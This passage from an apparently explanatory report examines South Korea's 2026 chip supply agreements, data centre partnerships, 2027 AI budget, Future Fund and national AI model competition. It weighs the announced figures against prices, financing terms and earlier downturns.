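If prices stay at the mid-2026 level and volume grows, SK Hynix could earn $750 billion by selling about half of its DRAM to the partners. If the average price halves, selling them all of its DRAM would still fall slightly short and leave none for makers of phones and PCs. Even the lower estimate of $600 billion to $650 billion would require more than 80% of its output at that price. At one-third of the mid-2026 price, roughly the price of conventional DRAM at the end of 2025, $750 billion would be out of reach. Sales of flash memory would add a little revenue.

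HBM complicates this calculation because its price did not follow the surge in ordinary DRAM. If Nvidia bought $400 billion of memory from SK Hynix over five years, all of it HBM at $1,000 a stack, it would receive 80 million stacks a year, enough for 10 million GPUs with eight stacks each. Those GPUs would need about 25 GW of new data centres every year, three times what Korea plans to build in its whole first phase. At $2,000 a stack, the figure would be 12.5 GW a year.

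SK Hynix could reach $400 billion with fewer GPUs because Nvidia would also buy other kinds of memory, and its future accelerators will probably carry more and larger HBM stacks. But the agreement still depends on AI companies continuing to build data centres at an enormous rate, memory becoming a larger part of each machine, or HBM prices rising a lot.

The available price forecasts cover only the beginning of the period. TrendForce expected contract prices for server DRAM to keep rising through the second half of 2027, though more slowly, and thought flash memory might already be in surplus by then. More than three of the five years come after 2027, and many of the new plants should start production in those years.

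### The two totals in won

Korean officials converted the $950 billion to 1,375 trillion won, which implies an exchange rate of about 1,447 won to the dollar. Another total given for the same agreements, 1,392 trillion won, implies a rate of about 1,465. The Korea Times used the higher rate when it converted a separate sum, 4,000 trillion won, to $2.73 trillion.

SK's part also appears as both 1,085 trillion and 1,100 trillion won for the same reason. At the exchange rate on the day of the June announcement, about 1,543 won to the dollar, the whole $950 billion would have been worth 1,466 trillion won. Chipmakers usually sell memory in dollars but pay most of their Korean staff and builders in won, so a stronger won would reduce what the agreements are worth to SK and Samsung even if every customer bought as planned.

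### Whether the numbers are inflated

Some analysts suspected the companies had merely put a large figure on memory that customers were already going to buy. Yongseok Kim, a professor at Gachon University's semiconductor college, called the announcement a "recap of already known cooperation plans" in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Report a Surge in Chip Requests*. Others pointed out that the companies had disclosed no guaranteed quantities or prices.

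If customers had already contracted for the chips, the $950 billion is less new but more certain. If the companies have only a general plan, the figure is new but could shrink a great deal. Each criticism is probably true of different parts of the total. The SK–Nvidia partnership repackages plans from June, some customers have since completed supply agreements, and much of the rest has no published terms.

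Chey had anticipated this criticism at the summit, where he said the announcement was "actually quite realistic", not reckless. He said he would not be surprised if Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, soon told him Nvidia's five-year figures were too low. Broadcom's chief executive had told him the company's memory needs would probably exceed the available supply.

Chey's answer also suggests where the numbers came from. He was talking about how much memory Nvidia projected it would need over the next five years. If SK based its $500 billion on that projection, the figure is the dollar value of a customer's forecast, which Nvidia could lower as easily as raise. Chey was probably right about demand in July 2026, when memory was scarce. But his reply does not address the data centres in the total, or what happens to the dollar value if prices fall while demand for chips keeps growing.

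In June 2026, Micron had about $100 billion in long-term agreements with customers, and more than half of its revenue was moving to such agreements, according to *마이크론 "1000억달러 규모 장기 전략 고객 계약 체결"* (박, 2026). SK's $750 billion is about 7.5 times as much, although SK Hynix's share of the DRAM market is only about 1.4 times Micron's. Even the $600 billion to $650 billion estimated for memory is about 6 to 6.5 times Micron's figure. Micron may be counting only minimum purchases, or agreements with shorter terms. But SK's lead in HBM doesn't easily explain such a large gap, which suggests that SK counted expected purchases as well as guaranteed ones.

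The Information wrote that letters of intent "are not worth the paper they're written on", citing Nvidia's September 2025 letter with OpenAI, which the companies dropped a few months later. Nvidia has a stronger reason to keep its agreement with SK Hynix because it cannot build accelerators without HBM, but it has much less need for SK Telecom's data centre.

### How long-term memory agreements held up in earlier downturns

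Memory makers have sold through long-term agreements before, and these did not protect them from falling prices. In 2021 Micron told investors that agreements on annual volumes covered more than 75% of its revenue, up from around 10% five years earlier. In the downturn that followed, its revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023.

SK Hynix's revenue fell by about a third in 2019, after the previous boom, and by more than a quarter in 2023, when it made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. Companies seldom publish how much of an agreed volume their customers bought, so it is hard to tell how much of such a fall comes from customers buying less than they agreed to and how much from lower prices. Either would reduce SK's $750 billion total.

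The older agreements were generally weaker than those of 2026, typically running for about a year and leaving the price open to negotiation. According to TrendForce's account of the Aju News report, Samsung accepted deals as short as one quarter until 2025 but now wants at least three years for every new contract. Few memory agreements as long as those announced in San Francisco have therefore been through a downturn.

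SK Hynix's newer agreements place stronger obligations on customers to buy. The Technology Express reported that the new contracts generally required deposits of 10% to 30% of their value and guaranteed a minimum price. These terms should make the new agreements more likely to be honored than those of 2021, provided the minimum price is not far below the market price.

Such terms are unlikely to cover the full $750 billion. Deposits of 10% to 30% would total $75 billion to $225 billion. SK Hynix planned capital spending of a little under 50 trillion won (about $33 billion) in 2026, so even $75 billion would pay for more than two years of investment at that rate. Neither SK nor its customers announced prepayments close to that size at the summit.

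SK Hynix has also reportedly stopped accepting a maximum price in its new agreements, unlike Micron, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Removes Price Cap in Memory Long-Term Agreements* (2026). If the shortage continues, the company would earn more, and price increases alone could make Chey's prediction that the figures are too low come true. The lack of a maximum also gives customers a stronger reason to renegotiate or look for another supplier. TrendForce warned that they could seek to change volumes, prices and delivery dates if spending on AI is lower than expected. SK Hynix would then have to choose between enforcing the contract and keeping a customer it needs for the next generation of chips.

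## The data centre, robot and software agreements signed beside the chip deals

Companies used the summit to announce agreements on data centres, robots, vehicles, software and research as well as chips. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, kept the non-chip agreements separate from the $950 billion. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *靑 “SK 7500억달러·삼성 2000억달러…美 반도체 기업과 9500억달러 협력* (2026), he discussed chips first, then data centres and physical AI.

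The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, counted Hyundai's robot and vehicle projects towards the $950 billion in a Facebook post that Kim reported for Edaily. But Samsung's $200 billion and SK's $750 billion already add up to that amount without Hyundai. The only overlap between these agreements and the $950 billion is SK Telecom's data centre with Nvidia, which the companies include in their $500 billion partnership.

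| Data centre agreement | Size | Money announced | First capacity due | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | Up to 2 GW | Part of the $500 billion partnership | 2027 | Letter of intent |
| SK Telecom and Anthropic | About 1 GW | None | No date | MOU |
| SK Telecom and AWS | Gigawatt scale in the long term | None | 2027 (existing Ulsan project) | No signed document announced |
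| Naver and Nvidia | 200 MW by 2028, later 1 GW | $1 billion | First half of 2027 | Planned investment with conditions |
| Naver and Brookfield | The same site | Up to $9 billion | First half of 2027 | Non-binding term sheet |

### SK Telecom's three partners

According to Converge Digest, the July letters of intent capped SK Telecom's June project with Nvidia at 2 GW and named the main equipment as Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest accelerator system, with HBM4 memory from SK Hynix. Nvidia also promised SK Telecom priority in receiving Vera Rubin systems. SK Telecom could build only a few hundred megawatts and still be within the terms.

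2 GW would cost $84 billion to $100 billion at the costs per gigawatt estimated earlier. SK Telecom's whole AI business had revenue of $115 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea’s largest AI data center*. The lower estimate is about 180 times that revenue annualised, so nearly all the money would have to come from partners, lenders or other parts of SK Group.

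The MOU with Anthropic sets out a basic framework for building gigawatt-scale data centres in Korea. According to The Korea Herald, Kim Yong-beom put the project at 1 GW and told reporters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed willing to go to 2 or even 3 GW. Kim was giving his impression of a private meeting, and Amodei had made any expansion depend partly on quick permits.

Korean officials described the agreement as "investment and cooperation" without saying who would invest. *SK Forms 'AI Alliance' with NVIDIA, Microsoft, and Anthropic* (Kim, 2026) reports that SK Telecom has had a stake in Anthropic since 2023, when a strategic investment began their partnership. Anthropic might help pay for the data centre's buildings and equipment, or it might only rent them. A long lease could be almost as useful to SK Telecom as a direct investment, because banks lend more readily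 to a data centre that already has a tenant.

The agreement with AWS is the vaguest of the three. SK Telecom and AWS are already building an about 100 MW data centre in Ulsan and want to expand to other parts of the country, reaching gigawatt scale in the long term. The science ministry's list of six signed agreements, which 서 reported, does not include AWS.

### Naver's 200 megawatts at Sejong

Naver, which runs Korea's largest search engine, has the most detailed plan. It would expand its data centre in the city of Sejong to 200 MW of AI capacity by 2028 and eventually to 1 GW. Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver itself, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, would provide up to $9 billion for the project. Naver would pay for the rest.

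The expansion's financing was new, but its size and date were the same as in Naver's June plan. According to the Miami Herald, that plan was to open 55 MW in the first half of 2027, then reach 100 MW later that year and 200 MW in 2028. NVIDIA (2026) announced the expansion as more than tripling the 55 MW project unveiled in June.

Accounts differed on how firm that financing was. NAVER (2026) told its investors that Brookfield "will fund" up to $9 billion and Nvidia "will invest" $1 billion. *韓, AIDC 체급 키웠다...기가와트급 글로벌 경쟁 '첫발'* (이, 2026) reported that Naver had secured a confirmed investment of $10 billion. Nvidia's announcement is more cautious, and probably more accurate, because it gives the conditions. Brookfield had signed a non-binding term sheet, a list of proposed terms for a future contract. Nvidia would invest only after Naver had secured at least $9 billion in committed financing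 from other sources. If Brookfield committed only $7 billion, Naver would have to find another $2 billion before Nvidia had to invest anything.

The $10 billion would also cover only 200 MW of the 1 GW that officials mentioned alongside it. That works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, close to the other estimates for Korean sites. At that rate, the remaining 800 MW would cost another $40 billion, almost five times Naver's 2025 sales of $8.2 billion. Brookfield wants to continue into later phases but has not offered an amount for them.

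### Where the 5 GW and 2 million GPUs come from

Kim Yong-beom said that Korean and foreign companies would pursue joint investment in about 5 GW of data centres with about 2 million GPUs. He specified only one part of that total, Anthropic's 1 GW. The announced projects add up to about 5 GW if each reaches its full size: 2 GW for SK Telecom and Nvidia, 1 GW for Anthropic, about 1 GW for AWS and 1 GW for Naver.

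This is the most likely way to reach 5 GW, but it combines projects at very different stages. Naver had a financing plan for only 200 MW, and AWS was building only the Ulsan project, of about 100 MW. Counting those amounts instead of the two companies' long-term goals lowers the total to 3.3 GW, of which 3 GW depends on a letter of intent and an MOU.

Officials may instead have repeated the 5 GW that SK had promised in June for the first phase of its own programme. The number of GPUs makes this less likely, because Edaily reported that SK expected to install 3 million in its 5 GW, not 2 million.

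| | Capacity | GPUs | Watts per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit total | 5 GW | 2 million | 2,500 |
| Naver at Sejong | 200 MW | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| SK's first phase, as planned in June | 5 GW | 3 million | 1,667 |

SK's figure is low partly because its 5 GW probably covers the computers but not all the cooling and power losses. Edaily also reports that the 5 GW would use 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, but a site drawing exactly 5 GW all year would use only 43.8. Using 50 terawatt-hours a year means an average draw of 5.7 GW, or about 1,900 watts per GPU, which is close to Naver's 2,000.

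The summit's figure of 2,500 watts per GPU is therefore on the high side. At Naver's 2,000 watts, 5 GW would power 2.5 million GPUs, not 2 million. Part of the difference could be that newer accelerators generally use more power, and NVIDIA expects Naver to install some older Blackwell systems along with Vera Rubin. Officials might also have left AWS's gigawatt out of the GPU count, since AWS designs some of its own accelerators, which are not GPUs. The other 4 GW would power 2 million GPUs at 2,000 watts each, but 5 GW and 2 million are both round numbers, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

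The summit total of 2 million GPUs is not an order either. The companies have named a site and date only for Naver's 100,000. In 2025, Nvidia promised Korea about 260,000.

### Whether the 5 GW is new

Almost all of the 5 GW was probably already in the June plan, which called for 8.4 GW in its first phase, including 5 GW from SK and 1 GW from Naver. The summit agreements cover 4 GW with SK Telecom and 1 GW with Naver, so they fit within the two companies' existing plans. SK Telecom (2026) had also already announced the expansion of Ulsan to gigawatt scale on 5 July.

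According to Kim, SK presented its San Francisco agreements as a way to carry out the June plan. The national target did not change after the summit and was still 18.4 GW by 2035 when the government launched an alliance of data centre companies on 29 July, according to Money Today's *Government launches AIDC Alliance… 18.4GW AI data center push gains momentum* (2026). An additional 5 GW would have raised the target to 23.4 GW.

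In June, SK Telecom expected to switch on its 5 GW in stages from 2029, but its first site with Nvidia is due in 2027, so some of the capacity may arrive earlier. The meetings mainly added possible customers and investors for data centres that Korean companies already wanted to build, although Kim Yong-beom said the meetings had "further expanded the scale" of the megaprojects.

### Who would own and use the data centres

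Brookfield plans to set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, that would own most of the equipment in Naver's expansion. This company would buy the GPUs and other data centre equipment, according to The Korea Times' *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (2026). A new Naver subsidiary would lease the computing power, sell it to outside customers and pay Brookfield's company for its use. Naver would avoid a huge upfront purchase, but Brookfield would receive a share of the income for years.

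Naver and Nvidia say the site will serve AI developers in Korea and the United States, along with Korean businesses and government bodies. They call it "sovereign AI" infrastructure, although a Canadian firm would own the machines and American companies could rent them. A Korean operator would still run the site in Korea under Korean law, which may be enough for a hospital or ministry that has to keep its data in the country. The government would have less control than if it owned the equipment, especially if foreign customers had already booked most of the capacity.

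SK Telecom would build the 2 GW with Nvidia and sell computing power across the Asia-Pacific region, but it has not settled who would own the equipment. Anthropic would presumably use its gigawatt to run its Claude models, and AWS would rent computing power to its cloud customers. GS, which was to build the other 2.4 GW of the June plan, had no agreement at the summit. In November the Korea Economic Daily reported that Anthropic was in exclusive talks to become the main customer of GS's Donghae site, but neither company confirmed the talks, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026).

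Foreign use is part of the government's plan. At the launch of the data centre alliance, participants called for the sites to become "export factories", according to Money Today's *AIDC Alliance Launches... "AI Data Centers Must Become Export Factories" (Comprehensive)* (2026). Korea would earn money by selling computing power abroad, as it does with chips. It would supply the land and electricity, while foreign companies would receive much of the payment for the accelerators. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so the benefit to Korea depends heavily on what the operators charge and how much tax and rent they pay.

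이 gives the case for building at this scale anyway. A company with a gigawatt of computing power is in a stronger position to negotiate for scarce chips and electricity, and SK Telecom's priority access to Vera Rubin supports that argument. 이 also describes a single cluster of about a gigawatt as practically the minimum for training a very large model from scratch. That is a weaker argument for the San Francisco agreements, because Naver's first phase is only a fifth of that size and SK Telecom may spread its 2 GW over several sites.

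### Whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales

Nvidia would invest $1 billion in Naver, and Naver's project would then spend several billion dollars on Nvidia's GPUs. Investors call this circular financing. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer and the customer spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $1 billion in sales even though no outside money has come in, which makes demand look stronger than it is. If demand for AI later falls, the chipmaker loses orders and its shares in the customer lose value at the same time.

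The effect in this deal is fairly small. If two-thirds of the $10 billion went to computing equipment, as in the earlier estimate for Korean data centres, Nvidia and its suppliers would receive about $6.7 billion. Nvidia's investment would cover 15% of that. More importantly, Nvidia does not have to pay until others have committed nine times as much. Nvidia would also own part of an established company with income from search, shopping and payments, so its stake would keep some value even if the data centre failed.

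However, Nvidia is a founding partner in Brookfield's global AI infrastructure programme. If part of the $9 billion comes from that programme, it may include some of Nvidia's own money. The companies have not said how much, if any.

The project still needs customers who will pay enough for the computing power. If 100,000 GPUs run all year, they provide 876 million GPU-hours. To recover $9 billion in five years, even without interest, Brookfield's company would have to collect $1.8 billion a year. That is about $2.05 per GPU-hour if customers use every GPU all the time, and about $4.10 if they use half the capacity. Naver would have to charge more than that to cover electricity and staff.

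The companies have not disclosed who would bear the loss if there were too few customers. If Naver's subsidiary has to pay a fixed fee, Naver carries most of the risk, and $1.8 billion is more than a fifth of its 2025 sales. If the fee depends on how much computing power the subsidiary sells, Brookfield carries the risk. Nvidia would be fairly safe either way, since it would already have been paid for the GPUs.

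In the Naver deal, Nvidia has no announced obligation to lease the site or buy unsold computing power. It has made a larger commitment in Texas, where Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to pay $35 billion for 700 MW of computing capacity, according to *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026). Nvidia holds the lease on the Texas site, supplies the chips and has invested in Lambda, the company that will run the site. If Anthropic stopped paying, Nvidia could still have to pay the rent.

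Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, said the investments had moved the company's plans into a "robust execution phase". Nvidia, Naver and Brookfield argue that countries need secure computing capacity of their own and that together they can build it faster. That argument supports building a data centre but does not explain why a supplier should help pay for it. A better explanation is that Nvidia gets a large customer that is less likely to switch to another chip designer, and Naver gets a closer relationship with the company that decides who receives scarce GPUs first.

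Naver and SK Telecom both plan to build with DSX, Nvidia's standard design for a whole data centre, including its chips, networking, software and cooling. Adding a competitor's processors later would be possible but inconvenient. That could be bad for Korean designers such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions, whose chips the government wants data centres to use.

### Hyundai's robots and Waymo's cars

Hyundai Motor Group and Nvidia agreed to develop a "robot reference platform", a standard set of hardware and software for building and testing AI robots. Universities and startups could use it instead of designing every part themselves. Nam reported that Hyundai also plans a Robot Application Center in Korea. The companies gave no budget or opening date for either, and the ministry did not list the project among the six signed agreements.

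The plan builds on an October 2025 agreement in which Hyundai and Nvidia promised to work with the government on an investment of about $3 billion in physical AI. That agreement included 50,000 Nvidia GPUs and a "Physical AI Application Center", according to Nvidia. The new robot centre may be the same project under another name.

A shared platform could save small Korean robot makers a lot of time. It would also give Nvidia an early advantage, because startups that develop robots with Nvidia's software will find it easiest to use Nvidia's chips in the finished product. Hyundai would learn what other robot makers need, which could help it find customers for the robot plant it plans at Saemangeum.

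Hyundai's other partner was Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Hyundai builds the cars, and Waymo adds its self-driving system. The group calls this an "autonomous vehicle foundry", another analogy with chip foundries. The Korea Herald reported that Hyundai had "unveiled" the plan at the summit, but Nam describes it as the continuation of an existing partnership.

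Hyundai makes the cars, a version of its electric IONIQ 5, at its plant in Georgia, so most of the assembly jobs will be in the United States and the cars avoid the American tariff on Korean vehicles. Neither company announced how many cars Waymo would buy. The arrangement lets Hyundai profit from driverless taxis without matching Waymo's software, but Waymo could also buy cars from other manufacturers. Hyundai is also hedging by combining its vehicles with Nvidia's self-driving platform, according to an Nvidia announcement.

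### Claude at Samsung and Nvidia at the universities

Samsung SDS signed a partnership agreement with Anthropic to sell and support Claude in Korea. The two companies will market it together, run trial projects for business customers and train "Applied AI Engineers" to install and maintain it. Samsung SDS will also help other Samsung companies adopt Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Neither company announced the agreement's value or a minimum number of users.

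Most of the payments for the model would go to Anthropic, while Samsung SDS would earn fees for installation and support. IT services companies normally earn money this way, and the fees could start coming in long before any of the new data centres open. The arrangement also gives Anthropic access to some of Korea's largest companies through a supplier they already use. Korean model developers face a strong competitor inside the country's biggest business group.

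Nvidia's joint laboratory with KAIST will be at the university's graduate school of AI in Seoul and will work on AI agents for the Korean language and Korean industry. Nvidia committed to fund and train researchers there for several years, and its cloud partners will provide computing power. Nvidia described the laboratory as the first joint AI laboratory between a Korean university and a global technology company.

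Two other centres were still being planned. One, with KAIST's mechanical engineering department, would study physical AI. The other, at Seoul National University, would cover more subjects, including foundation models and AI for science. Korea has been losing AI specialists to other countries, and well-equipped laboratories could persuade some researchers to stay. Much of the work would use Nvidia's Nemotron models, and students who learn on Nvidia's software are likely to prefer Nvidia when they later choose equipment for an employer.

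## State money and national AI models in Korea and Japan

On 1 September 2026 the South Korean government approved a 2027 budget bill with 21.3 trillion won for the three megaprojects and AI, about $16 billion at 1,328 won to the dollar, the rate in reports of the final budget vote. The June plan came to 1,461 trillion won, nearly all of it company money spread over many years. Five years of state spending at the 2027 level would total 107 trillion won, about 7% of the June plan.

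The main items below come from FNNews' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026).

| Item in the 2027 budget bill | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for a "frontier" Korean model | 3.9 |
| Training data for the same model | 0.8 |
| Physical AI | 3.1 |
| New special account for semiconductors | 2.6 |
| Support for the southwestern chip cluster | 1.5 |
| Electricity grid, including new capital for the state power company | 1.2 |
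| Water supply, including new capital for the state water company | 0.4 |
| Public AI services | 0.25 |
| Research, testing and export help for data centre suppliers | 0.24 |
| Land and a logistics centre at Saemangeum | 0.2 |

These items add up to about 14 trillion won, or less if the money for the southwestern cluster comes out of the special account. Most of the remaining 7 trillion is probably for smaller AI programmes, since FNNews puts public AI and Korean models at 12 trillion but itemises only about 5 trillion.

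The chipmakers get little from the state. The special account is about 0.3% of the 800 trillion won that Samsung and SK Hynix are supposed to spend on four southwestern fabs. The state is mostly paying for AI models and for infrastructure the companies would not build themselves, such as transmission lines and reservoirs.

The 2027 budget bill would give the science ministry 9.42 trillion won for AI, 84% more than in 2026, as 서 (2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The ministry says this is 57% of all government spending on AI, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. The ministry's share includes 250 billion won for "AI for All", enough to rent about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, which officials expect to serve 10 million users a day, or a fifth of the population.

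### The rising price of a GPU

The South Korean government's GPUs have become much more expensive. It paid about 112 million won each for its first 13,000. In June 2026 it set aside about 2 trillion won, or about 200 million won each, for another 10,000, some of them Vera Rubin systems, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. The 2027 bill includes 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs of the Vera Rubin class, or 385 million won ($290,000) each.

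The newest GPUs are far more powerful, and the price of 385 million won each probably also covers servers, networking and perhaps some running costs. Even so, this price casts doubt on the estimated cost of the private data centres. The 400,000 GPUs in a one-gigawatt site would cost 154 trillion won at that price, more than twice the 65 trillion budgeted for the whole site in the June plan. Newer chips use more power, so fewer would fit, and large private buyers may get better prices, but these differences would have to be very large to close the gap.

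### The Future Response Fund

Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced the Future Response Fund on 5 July, saying Korea should not "squander" the extra tax from the chip boom (Connor, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*, 2026). English-language Korean newspapers call it the Future Fund. The fund would help pay for the megaprojects, and for housing, jobs and start-up support for people in their twenties and thirties.

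The fund draws on "windfall revenue", which is forecast tax above the long-term trend, and "excess tax revenue", which is tax collected above the official forecast. If the trend points to 400 trillion won of tax, the government forecasts 500 trillion because chip profits are high, and it collects 520 trillion, the windfall is 100 trillion and the excess is 20 trillion. The government can plan to spend the windfall when it writes the budget, but it learns the size of the excess only later.

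The expected size of the fund doubled in under four months. In August, officials expected at least 100 trillion won (Jun, 2026, *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*). The September budget bill included 162.3 trillion won for the fund, including 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue. After the budget vote in December, the budget ministry expected to add 39.2 trillion won of excess tax revenue, for an opening total of 201.5 trillion won (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr*).

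Only a small part of the fund is for AI. The government proposed spending 45.4 trillion won from it in 2027 on AI and advanced industries, young people, regional growth and training (김, *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*, 2026). The 4.7 trillion won for the frontier model comes from the fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026).

Saving money in good years makes sense when so much tax comes from two memory makers, whose profits can disappear in a downturn. Korean companies pay much of their corporate tax the year after they earn the profit, so a fall in memory prices in 2027 would affect the fund mainly in 2028. But the fund and the $950 billion in chip deals both depend on memory prices. If prices fell, the state would have less new money for AI just as Samsung and SK Hynix were cutting their own investment.

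### What parliament decided

The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reports that total spending will be 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than the original 2026 budget and the largest increase on record. The Assembly added 4.1 trillion won to the government's proposal.

The main dispute was over the new fund. The conservative People Power Party, the largest opposition party, wanted to use the extra tax revenue to repay government debt. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reports that, under the compromise, the government gets its fund but can change the fund's spending by only 20%, instead of 30%, without asking parliament. The government may also use surplus money in the fund to redeem its bonds.

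The parties also cut the fund's 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, 조 (2026) reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. That leaves roughly 160 trillion won in reserve. Rebuilding Korea, a smaller party, complained that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the matter in private and that committee scrutiny of the fund had practically stopped.

Parliament seems to have left the AI money intact. After the vote, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) still put the science ministry's AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, the same as in the bill. The frontier model accounts for half of that sum, so a cut to it would have lowered the total. *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) reports that parliament also approved 39.4 trillion won for government research of all kinds, including 4 trillion for AI. The research figure overlaps with the ministry's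 AI budget, so adding the two would count some of the money twice.

### The competition to build a national model

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a competition to develop an AI model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign company. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the science ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and the AI business of the games company NC. The ministry planned to test the teams about every six months, each time dropping the weakest and giving that team's computing power to the others, until two remained.

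Kan and colleagues report that in the first round the ministry rented GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver for the three other teams, equivalent to about 3,000 of Nvidia's older H100s. It also spent about $45 million on shared training data, such as books, news and television broadcasts, and gave each team about $2 million to buy its own data. It offered each team another $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the state's budget for the whole competition at about $350 million.

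In January 2026, the ministry removed NC AI, which came last, and also Naver. Naver's model used vision and audio encoders from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. These encoders turn pictures and sound into data a language model can use. The ministry allowed teams to copy foreign designs but required them to train every part from scratch. It clarified this only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own encoders and could replace the Chinese ones at any time.

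The rule was reasonable for a project about independence, since a Korean model with Chinese parts could carry over their flaws or licence conditions. Announcing it after the deadline was unfair to Naver. The ministry filled one of the two empty places with Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees.

The ministry eliminated Motif when the second round ended in August. The decision puzzled many people because Motif's model had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of AI models, which the ministry said put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). The ministry published the full scores nine days later, at Motif's request and with the other teams' consent (최, 안 and 서, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, 2026).

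| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

User scores determined the result. On benchmarks and expert marks alone, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points, just behind Upstage, and LG would have come last with 50.1. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said the marks from ordinary citizens, worth 10 of the 25 user points, did not change who advanced. The professional users, who gave the other 15 points, therefore had a lot of influence.

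Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling". They point out that users knew whose model they were testing and so may have favoured famous names. The experts scored criteria such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour a company the size of LG. Kan and colleagues also heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, although the competition required every team to publish its technology.

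The ministry has a case, because benchmarks do not measure whether a hospital or a bank can use a model, and the teams had raised no objection to the scoring rules before the evaluation. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation by Motif's model, which some people suspected had been tuned to the tests, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The rules were clear enough, but they rewarded the company most likely to spread a model through the Korean economy rather than the one that built the strongest model. User tests that hid the developers' names would have made the result much easier to defend.

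The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, up from 768. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won per team. The ministry first planned to choose two finalists by the end of the year but now expects to finish the evaluation around February 2027, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

### A second, much larger model project

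By then the government had decided that the competition was too small. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that, according to Ryu, companies and officials agreed that the contest had changed completely in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The new frontier AI project would have 10,000 GPUs in one place, compared with the 1,000 that each finalist would have had in 2027.

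The state would buy shares instead of giving grants, so the public could share in any profit. Companies would have to match the investment. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors (서, *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, 2026). Park warned that such a company could give a monopoly to a favoured group and that the government might press businesses to pay for it.

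The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied that the ministry had first planned to give the project to the competition's two finalists. It switched to an open call and to shares because giving 10,000 GPUs to a chosen company would have looked like favouritism. An open call resolves only part of Park's objection. Few Korean companies could find trillions of won, and several of those few need the government's help with land, power and permits.

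Ryu said Korea's frontier AI project could aim for a model close to China's best open ones, and called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed and choose the recipients around February. It had not decided whether to set up a new company or allow foreign investors.

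Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing to train its model, including experiments. The state's share of the frontier project is more than 200 times that. Motif's costs suggest that good researchers matter as much as the number of GPUs. They do not prove that the project is wasteful, because catching up with the leaders gets more expensive the closer a developer comes to them. Motif may apply, since Ryu promised startups a fair chance, but it has raised only $17 million and would find it very hard to match the state's investment.

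The Korea Herald reported that the American executives who dined with Lee in San Francisco had also urged Korea to build its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models would compete with a Korean one, were not at the dinner. The dinner probably did not start the project, because the science ministry had sent its draft budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, eight weeks earlier. Bae also told parliament that the president had not ordered the project.

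### How Japan spends its money

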